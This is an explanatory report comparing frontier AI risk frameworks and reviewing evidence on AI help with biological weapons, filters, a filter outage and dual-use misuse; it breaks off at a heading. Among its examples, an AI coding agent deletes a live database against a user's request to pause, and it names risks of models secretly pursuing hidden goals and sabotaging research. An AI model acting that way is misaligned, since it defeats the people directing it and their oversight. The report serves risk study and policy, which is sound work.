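# Technical fields cited as routes to AI catastrophe: what is feared in each, how plausible it is, and what is proposed

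## Which fields are on the lists, and how they are chosen

A catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is a risk that an AI system will cause very large-scale harm or help someone cause it. The discussion mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write text and code, analyse images, and increasingly work as AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The policy debate took much of its present shape in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England and issued a declaration that singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as dangers of frontier AI. The meeting also led to a series of scientific assessments, the second of which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

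Regulators and companies have drawn up lists of the technical fields that worry them most. Nearly all the lists include biology and cyber attacks, but they differ in which other fields they include and in how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. These differences matter because a developer tests its models and prepares its safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, restricted access) mainly for the fields on its own list.

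### Five basic terms

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system as a tool. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives the everyday example of scammers who used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and talked people into paying fees or installing malicious software.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. This incident, which the World Internet Conference also recounts, was not a loss of control in this sense, because the platform could still restrict the agent, and did.

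Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other resources available to them. Suppose a home cook gets four soufflés in ten to rise with a recipe book and seven in ten with a chatbot's advice. The uplift is three soufflés in ten.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and what part AI plays. People do something similar when they buy a window lock because they think a burglar would most likely come through the back window during the holidays. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers uses the term "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

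A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Setting the threshold in advance is meant to avoid arguments about safeguards once a model reaches it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve developers with published policies and counts capability thresholds among the common elements.

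Thresholds usually come in steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower step for harm that is significant but not severe.

### Six lists side by side

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. According to CSET (2025), a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code must always assess four specified risks and also look for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the English text of the relevant chapter.

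OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the same four risks in much the same words, because the company wrote it partly to comply with the Code. Like Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it is a company's plan for its own models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) instead proposes rules for governments to impose on all large developers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports experiments on 18 models in seven risk areas. Bengio and colleagues survey the science and recommend no particular policy.

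| Field | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Bengio and colleagues | Shanghai AI Lab | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As deception and self-replication | As misalignment |
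| Automated AI research | Under loss of control | Under loss of control | Yes, with research in other key fields | No section of its own | Yes | Yes, together with misalignment |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Further entries | Signatories must look for others | None | None | Criminal content, unreliability, jobs, human autonomy | Collusion between AI systems | None |

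Developers can treat fields marked "yes" in the table very differently. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats but, citing the classified knowledge and physical barriers they involve, builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list manipulation, but both call their approach to it exploratory.

The lists differ most in what they mean by automated AI research. Google DeepMind's highest threshold is a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Under a similar heading, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models appear to share their developers' objective while secretly pursuing a different one. That tests for misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend) rather than research ability, and a model could have either one without the other.

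The lists differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, assesses four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. It omits cyber attacks, which Anthropic tracks in separate work. Anthropic's proposal to governments four months later includes cyber attacks but leaves out chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in force alongside the newer document, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists nuclear threats only as a subject for further research, and manipulation is neither tracked nor listed for research.

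This is partly because the documents have different purposes and partly because the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, notes that there is no stable scientific consensus and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems. The lists are best read as working priorities, which their owners have already revised and will revise again.

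### What counts as catastrophic

The threshold for "catastrophic" varies even more than the lists do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) contains a legal definition, which Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to when they write for regulators. Anthropic recommends that federal law follow it, and paraphrases it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model "will materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's compliance document under SB 53, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

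OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyber attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would fall far short of this threshold, though it would easily meet the one in the other OpenAI document. OpenAI says the high threshold lets it give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

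Anthropic also uses two meanings of "catastrophic". Its *Risk Report* uses the word in its plain sense, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and states that it does not use the statutory definition.

European law sets no minimum number of deaths. Under the Code's safety chapter, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Other features strengthen the case, including speed, irreversibility, and the power of a few actors to do disproportionate damage. A manipulation campaign that undermined an election could therefore qualify, which helps explain why manipulation is on the European list.

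Before interpreting a claim about catastrophic AI risk, it helps to check how severe a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. A statement that a model poses "low" catastrophic risk is much weaker if the author had only civilisation-scale disasters in mind.

### The duties attached to a list

Being on a list matters most when the list imposes duties. The EU Code requires signatories to assess every specified risk before releasing a model, and to release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. Companies decide for themselves what is acceptable, as CSET points out, but they must set the criteria in advance so that they cannot loosen them as a release date approaches.

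Anthropic's proposal would require more outside checking. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial test would considerably reduce the number of developers covered. The EU presumes systemic risk above the same computing threshold, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years. They had written the chapter with some 5 to 15 companies in mind.

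Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that they follow it, and report on all four listed risks at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell a government agency about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish its own view. The proposal also includes security programmes, whistleblower protections, and fines that grow with a company's global revenue.

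Anthropic offers a range of options on the hardest question, whether the state may stop a release. An agency could forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation, or it could be required to persuade a court first. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, so the proposal partly shows what a leading company is prepared to accept.

### How a field gets onto a list

Anthropic explains how it chooses risks in an appendix to the February *Risk Report*. The company argues that concentrating on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards than thin work on many. It looks for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. AI must also clearly add to the danger that other technologies and background conditions already create.

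Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done little damage in the past, unless it sees a specific reason why AI would change the pattern. It considers how hard a threat is to spot early and respond to, because the case for prevention is stronger when people can expect less warning. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would prepare the company for others.

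Sabotage is an example of how these criteria combine. The fear is that an AI model with wide access inside a company or government might tamper with research or decisions. Anthropic gave this priority because the worst versions could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and because working on it would give the company early practice with problems it expects later. There is little history to check this fear against, since AI models with that kind of access are new.

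OpenAI applies five criteria. The harm must have a plausible causal path, be severe, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. The most debatable criterion is that OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. This makes sense for a document built on thresholds, but it favours fields in which good tests exist. Even a large danger goes into a separate category for research if nobody yet knows how to measure it.

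### A worked example of expected damage

Anthropic combines damage and likelihood into expected damage, which is the probability of each potential harm multiplied by its size, added up across all the harms.

expected damage = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

In an invented example, a café owner has a 90% chance in the coming year that a customer will spill coffee on a cushion, which costs €20 to clean, and a 1% chance that a water pipe will burst and do €30,000 of damage. The expected damage is 0.9 × €20 = €18 from the spill and 0.01 × €30,000 = €300 from the pipe, so the owner should worry more about the pipe, even though it will almost certainly hold.

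The result depends heavily on that 1%. If the true chance were 0.1%, the pipe would contribute only €30. Estimates of rare catastrophes have the same weakness to a greater degree, because there are few past cases to base the probability on. Anthropic makes rough numerical estimates for some threats and reasons informally about others.

Now suppose the owner connects a new coffee machine to the pipe, and the chance of a burst rises from 1% to 1.2%. The pipe's expected damage is now €360, of which €60 is due to the machine. If a plumber then fits an automatic valve that limits the damage from any flood to €3,000, the expected damage drops to 0.012 × €3,000 = €36. The valve works just as well if frost bursts the pipe.

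### Should only the added risk count?

The €60 is the machine's marginal risk, the part that would not exist without it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, with various co-authors, have argued that debates about AI should concentrate on this part. If a search engine already turns up a piece of dangerous information, a model that repeats it adds little risk, however alarming the output looks. They also point out that an attacker who has a harmful text must still obtain materials or get past a mail filter. Defences at these later points correspond to the valve, because they also stop attackers who never used AI.

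Developers have largely accepted the first half of this. OpenAI's "net new" test is a test of marginal risk, and Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Choosing the baseline is harder. Google DeepMind also considers other companies' public models, reasoning that if these are equally capable and poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk. That is true of one release at a time, but if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own release, and protection across the industry settles at the level of the most careless company. OpenAI keeps its 2021 baseline fixed when it judges what a model can do, but its framework lets it adjust the safeguards it requires, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

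Anthropic addresses the problem by reporting two assessments of risk. The first is the marginal risk its models add beyond that of other developers' models, and the second is the "absolute" risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can be low while the absolute risk rises, so judging whether the industry as a whole is safe requires the second assessment.

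Replies about defences further along vary by field. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models with dangerous cyber skills, partly because automated defence and social adaptation can reduce the harm. For biological, chemical and similar threats, it stresses that some defences are difficult to build. Anthropic concedes much of the point by devoting half of its proposal to resilience measures, which make an attack from any source harder to carry out or easier to recover from. It adds that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build and that nobody can improvise them in a crisis.

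Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail in some cases, and recommend defences both in models and in society. Marginal risk is therefore a sound measure of what a model adds, but a poor reason to leave models unguarded in fields where the other defences do not exist yet.

### Why autonomous weapons are missing

None of the six lists has an entry for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that military uses of frontier AI bring serious risks, but excludes them from its report as outside its research focus. Bengio and colleagues cover only emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and none of their risk chapters is about military systems. The EU Code comes closest to covering autonomous weapons, because it lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of systemic risk.

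The design of the companies' frameworks may explain why they omit military weapons. The companies assess what a user could do with a general-purpose model against its developer's wishes, and what the model might do unsupervised. An army that deliberately builds a weapon around specialised software fits neither case. This is an inference from the documents, and the companies may also have other motives. A field's absence from a list is not evidence that it is safe, because the selection criteria were written for AI developers' products, and armies buy many of their weapons elsewhere.

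## Biology: could AI help untrained people make known pathogens?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the decision as a precaution. The company had no proof that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, but test results had improved so much that it could no longer rule this out.

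Other developers were in the same position within months. OpenAI applied its safeguards for the "High" level to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its own tests gave an early warning.

These companies were concerned that AI could help a novice make a known pathogen, meaning a disease-causing organism that already exists. The next section covers the separate questions of help for trained scientists and of newly designed or altered pathogens.

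### Why biology usually ranks first

Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small release can grow into a large one while the attacker does nothing more. Anthropic gives this as the reason biological threats are unique. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to two new cases, then four, then eight, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. The pathogen may also evolve to escape a drug or vaccine that worked at the start. The argument is weaker for agents that barely spread between people, and it has no bearing on how likely an attack is.

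Anthropic's other reason is that genetic material has become cheaper to order and standard laboratory equipment easier to buy, so the difficulty of getting materials protects the public less than it once did. Lack of know-how therefore makes up more of the remaining barrier, and a chatbot might supply that know-how.

Only part of that know-how is written down. A bread recipe gives the weight of the flour, but a baker learns by feel when the dough has been kneaded enough. Laboratory work requires many such skills, as well as steps that everyone in a laboratory knows and nobody records. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. If tacit knowledge is a high barrier, a novice with perfect instructions will still fail.

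A realistic test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break national security law or the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers therefore measure AI's help indirectly, with exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks.

### Written plans and exam questions

The first experiments found little benefit from chatbots. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in which small teams had up to seven weeks to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, which means that chance could easily explain the gap. OpenAI published a similar experiment the same month, with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 as well as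 the internet gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but these differences were not significant either.

Later in 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory. The participants who had Claude did no better than those who had only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a lower barrier than many experts had assumed. The pilot was too small, and its tasks too basic, to establish much either way.

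Models' exam scores rose faster. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio helped develop and published in 2025, covers practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Experts set the human baseline by answering questions in their own specialities. They could look things up but could not consult colleagues or AI. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them. Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

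A test like this can show that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the answer. Anthropic tried a more realistic test, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, and Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

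This was the opposite of RAND's result, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. The study designs were similar but not identical, which may explain some of the difference. A plan that satisfies graders can also still fail in practice, and earlier trials of this kind were small, some with only eight to ten participants.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied a larger group of 57 novices. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long task, either with AI or without it. The study used eight sets of difficult biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

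Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, even though the models had their normal safeguards. That figure is for models from the first half of 2025, most of which predate the stricter filters.

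The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not using the models as effectively as they could. A beginner may ask the wrong question, or reject a correct answer because it looks strange. If so, these models could help novices more than they did in the study, and people may learn to get that extra help even if the models don't improve.

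### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

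Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a stocked laboratory but no technical instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that success meant completing the three central tasks.

Four people with AI managed it, and five without. In percentages, that is 5.2% against 6.6%.

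So few people succeeded that this result is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results mildly favour AI. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves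 less weight than the one they had registered.

Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. The models were often wrong on a task that called for precise technical answers, and a novice would have trouble noticing the errors.

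The most useful finding in this literature is that AI gave people a fourfold advantage on a computer but perhaps only a 1.4-fold one at the bench. Exam scores are therefore not a measure of how many people could now do the work. AI could still help more than the bench trial showed, because participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% never showed the models a photograph, and the newest models arrived only in the trial's last weeks.

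### How much concern is justified?

Part of the disagreement is about whether the success rate or the number of successes matters more. Suppose 100 people take up a difficult craft and five succeed. A tool that leaves the success rate at 5% but persuades another 100 people to try will double the number of successes to ten. A laboratory trial cannot detect whether AI persuades more people to try, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to turn up. Hong and colleagues did notice, however, that participants with AI started more of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also worry that a growing number of people could acquire enough rare knowledge to make an attempt.

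The models have also improved since 2025, and Anthropic no longer says only that it cannot rule out the risk. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August announcement about one of its most capable models, the company reports that its tests show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, though it does not refer specifically to novices. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report, gave a calmer assessment the same month, saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

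Sceptics can point out that the experiments left out much of what a real attack would require. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain those resources and carry out the whole project in secret. Even under the easier conditions of the experiments, more than nine in ten participants failed.

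Past attacks have also been rare. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, attempted biological attacks in the 1990s that caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory.

If hardly anyone wants to spread disease, better advice changes little, but this history is less reassuring if some people wanted to and lacked the skill, because better advice would remove that obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and failed, while the FBI's suspect had expert training and killed people, which suggests that skill was the obstacle. Two cases are limited evidence, but they do not support the view that novices will always fail.

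The evidence supports precaution more than alarm. AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage in practical work, though this is very uncertain, and models released since then are better. Because the possible harm is so large, even a small rise in its probability can matter.

### Filters and vetted access

The main safeguard on a commercial model is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those about dangerous subjects. When the classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, which replies instead.

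Legitimate and dangerous biology requests can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A stricter classifier lets fewer harmful requests through but turns away more students and doctors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with good reasons to ask. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

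Most everyday questions about symptoms and test results now get through to Fable 5, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. This makes it unusable for professional drug research and holds back people who might otherwise be developing treatments.

Vetted access is meant to reduce that problem by giving known users a less restricted model. In 2025, Anthropic manually checked whether these users' organisations were legitimate, whether the users complied with its policies and how well they protected information. The arrangements have since become more formal. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* tells life scientists to apply through a verification programme to use the model's advanced abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes another programme, which the company is setting up with the US government and which has begun to enrol participants.

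Scientific credentials cannot be the only test. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers scientists whom Anthropic blocked. The next section discusses this case.

Filters and vetting depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter. Anthropic's proposals to governments would therefore require developers to defend their systems against their own staff as well as outsiders, and to test those defences regularly with simulated break-ins. Evaluators who receive a model with its safeguards removed would have to protect it just as carefully.

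### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when the filters were introduced, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

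The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of these firms had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

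Anthropic then used another of its models to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately test a model's defences. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

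This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though people read only a small part of what the model had picked out. The more lasting damage is to confidence in the company's earlier assurances, because its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it believes other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

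A second failure on the same platforms supports that belief. A few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. It was accessible without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web notes that nobody took any model weights.

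In both cases, the filters were not running, and tests of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests would not have revealed that. No other developer has published a comparable account of its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others have no such gaps or have not looked for them.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could close its gap because the model ran on computers it controlled. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot filter requests, see suspicious patterns or close an account. A downloaded copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that training. Nobody can recall the copies once people have them.

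Filters on the best commercial models therefore keep an ability away from most people until an open-weight model has it too. The length of this delay depends on how far open models lag behind in biology specifically, which general rankings of models do not measure.

The proposed answer is to ensure that models lack knowledge of dangerous subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. It also calls for methods that durably remove such knowledge from a finished model, and for tests of whether someone can easily train it back in. These are research priorities, and the need for such tests shows that durable removal is still uncertain.

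A model that knows less about dangerous viruses will also be less useful to people who study vaccines against them, and a developer cannot make an exception for vetted scientists within a single open release. Open-weight models have large benefits, including low cost and freedom from any one company, so a general ban would sacrifice a lot to reduce one risk. Testing each model for dangerous biological ability before release makes more sense, because the developer cannot recall the model afterward.

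### Detection, protection and treatment

Biological resilience measures help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Anthropic sorts its proposals into prevention, detection and preparedness. Prevention includes screening orders for synthetic genes, which the next section explains.

Anthropic wants "pathogen-agnostic" surveillance, which looks for signs of any dangerous organism, including unlisted ones, whereas an ordinary test checks for one particular disease. For known pathogens, the main benefit is earlier detection, since doctors may not think to test for a disease they have never seen. The company also proposes standing forensic teams that could trace an outbreak to its source, so that attackers would have to expect to be identified.

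The proposals give priority to protecting the people who keep hospitals, power and water running. They call for stockpiles of high-quality respirators, preferably reusable, and factories that can quickly increase production. They also call for research, standards and investment to make it harder for disease to spread through the air in schools, hospitals and stations.

Such measures can make a great difference even when they are far from perfect. In the earlier example, each person infected two others and the tenth round brought 1,024 new cases. If masks and cleaner air reduced the number each person infected to 1.2, the tenth round would bring about six (1.2 to the tenth power is 6.2). Real epidemics are less regular than this invented example, but it shows how measures that modestly reduce each person's risk can have a much larger effect on an epidemic when many people are covered.

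Treatments take longest to prepare. Anthropic recommends more research on broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, because doctors could use them before anyone had fully identified the pathogen. It also favours vaccine technology that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease, with ingredients stockpiled and clinical trials planned in advance. AI could speed up some of this work by helping to design proteins and drugs, which is another reason not to bar biologists from the best models.

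The RAND report that Owens describes also treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, because an attacker who expects a quick and effective response has less to gain. This probably works better on a group with a political aim than on someone who only wants to cause harm. The larger obstacle is that governments have to pay for preparedness even in years when nothing happens. Anthropic wants a binding public review after every major biological incident, with legal deadlines for correcting any faults found, because institutions tend to forget the lessons of one outbreak before the next.

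## Biology: could AI help experts and states make new agents?

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five such cases. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before.

All five cases involved dual-use work, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Three concerned viruses and two mainly toxins. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and several had state support. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. It does not claim that they intended harm. It could not establish whether the work was meant for medicine or weapons, and notes that scientists in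 such programmes may not know either.

Across all the dual-use activity it found, Anthropic says its models' help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. In one of the five cases, the scientist used only older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. None of the five cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

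Anthropic banned the accounts, though the operator in one case was back within days. It used what it had learned to improve its safeguards and shared findings with authorities and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists linked to certain states routinely get around its access controls and use its models for significant dual-use research, but not as a sign that an AI-assisted attack is imminent.

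### How this differs from help for novices

The trials in the previous section tested whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The scientists in these cases were already competent and had colleagues, equipment and often public money, so the lack of practical skill that stopped most novices would not have stopped them.

A novel agent is a biological threat that someone has newly designed or altered. Experts and states trying to make one have no established method to follow, so they have to find out by experiment what works. AI could shorten that search. A state could also conduct it without AI, as the Soviet Union did with thousands of researchers, but AI might let it work faster and with a smaller staff, which would make the programme easier to hide.

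A designed pathogen could cause a worse pandemic than any in history, because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they do much damage to people, while a designer could aim for both. Doctors would also have no vaccine or routine test for a disease that had never existed before. The most extreme example is "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Some scientists fear that these microbes could threaten life of every kind.

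All this is far less certain than the danger from known pathogens. Living things are hard to redesign, and a change that strengthens one trait may weaken another. There is also no equivalent of the novice trials for experts, because experts are few and work in different specialities. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say this about its current models, but that does not mean it has found them to be dangerous.

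*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 experts on national security. Of those surveyed, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers barriers for less skilled people and states, so their answers are only partly about the experts discussed here.

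### Chatbots and biological design tools

Claude is a general-purpose model trained largely on text. Biologists can use it to explain papers, analyse results or draft proposals. Biological design tools are trained on DNA and protein sequences, or on the three-dimensional structures of molecules. A user can ask one to propose a protein, such as an enzyme that breaks down a stain at low temperature. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a closely related tool that predicts the shapes proteins fold into.

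These tools have begun to design whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Bettelheim and Owens describe a Stanford result from August 2026 as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature, but the 2025 work arguably fits that description and came earlier.

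Viruses of this kind cannot infect people, and doctors may one day use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The developers had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The experiment shows that a model can write a working genome for a very simple virus, but not whether a model could do the same for a virus that causes human disease.

Bettelheim and Owens summarise a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Many of these developers are universities or small companies, and their models need much less computing power than frontier models. Anthropic's proposed rules for governments would miss most of them because the thresholds for computing power and spending are high.

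Some experts nevertheless prefer specialised tools to general ones, because a program like AlphaFold does one job and does not plan or act on its own. The user also still has to make any molecule designed with such a tool and test whether it works, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA to do this.

### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that the software missed some AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, it worked with the software's makers on fixes. It gave the sensitive details to an outside biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them.

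*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a follow-up test of four of the repaired programs. Two detected the test sequences reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop other screening methods, because AI design will keep advancing.

This is one of the more encouraging episodes in the field because researchers found a weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, and the repairs mostly worked in a second test. It also depended on goodwill, since no law required the researchers to look for weaknesses or the companies to respond.

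### Judging intent from legitimate-looking research

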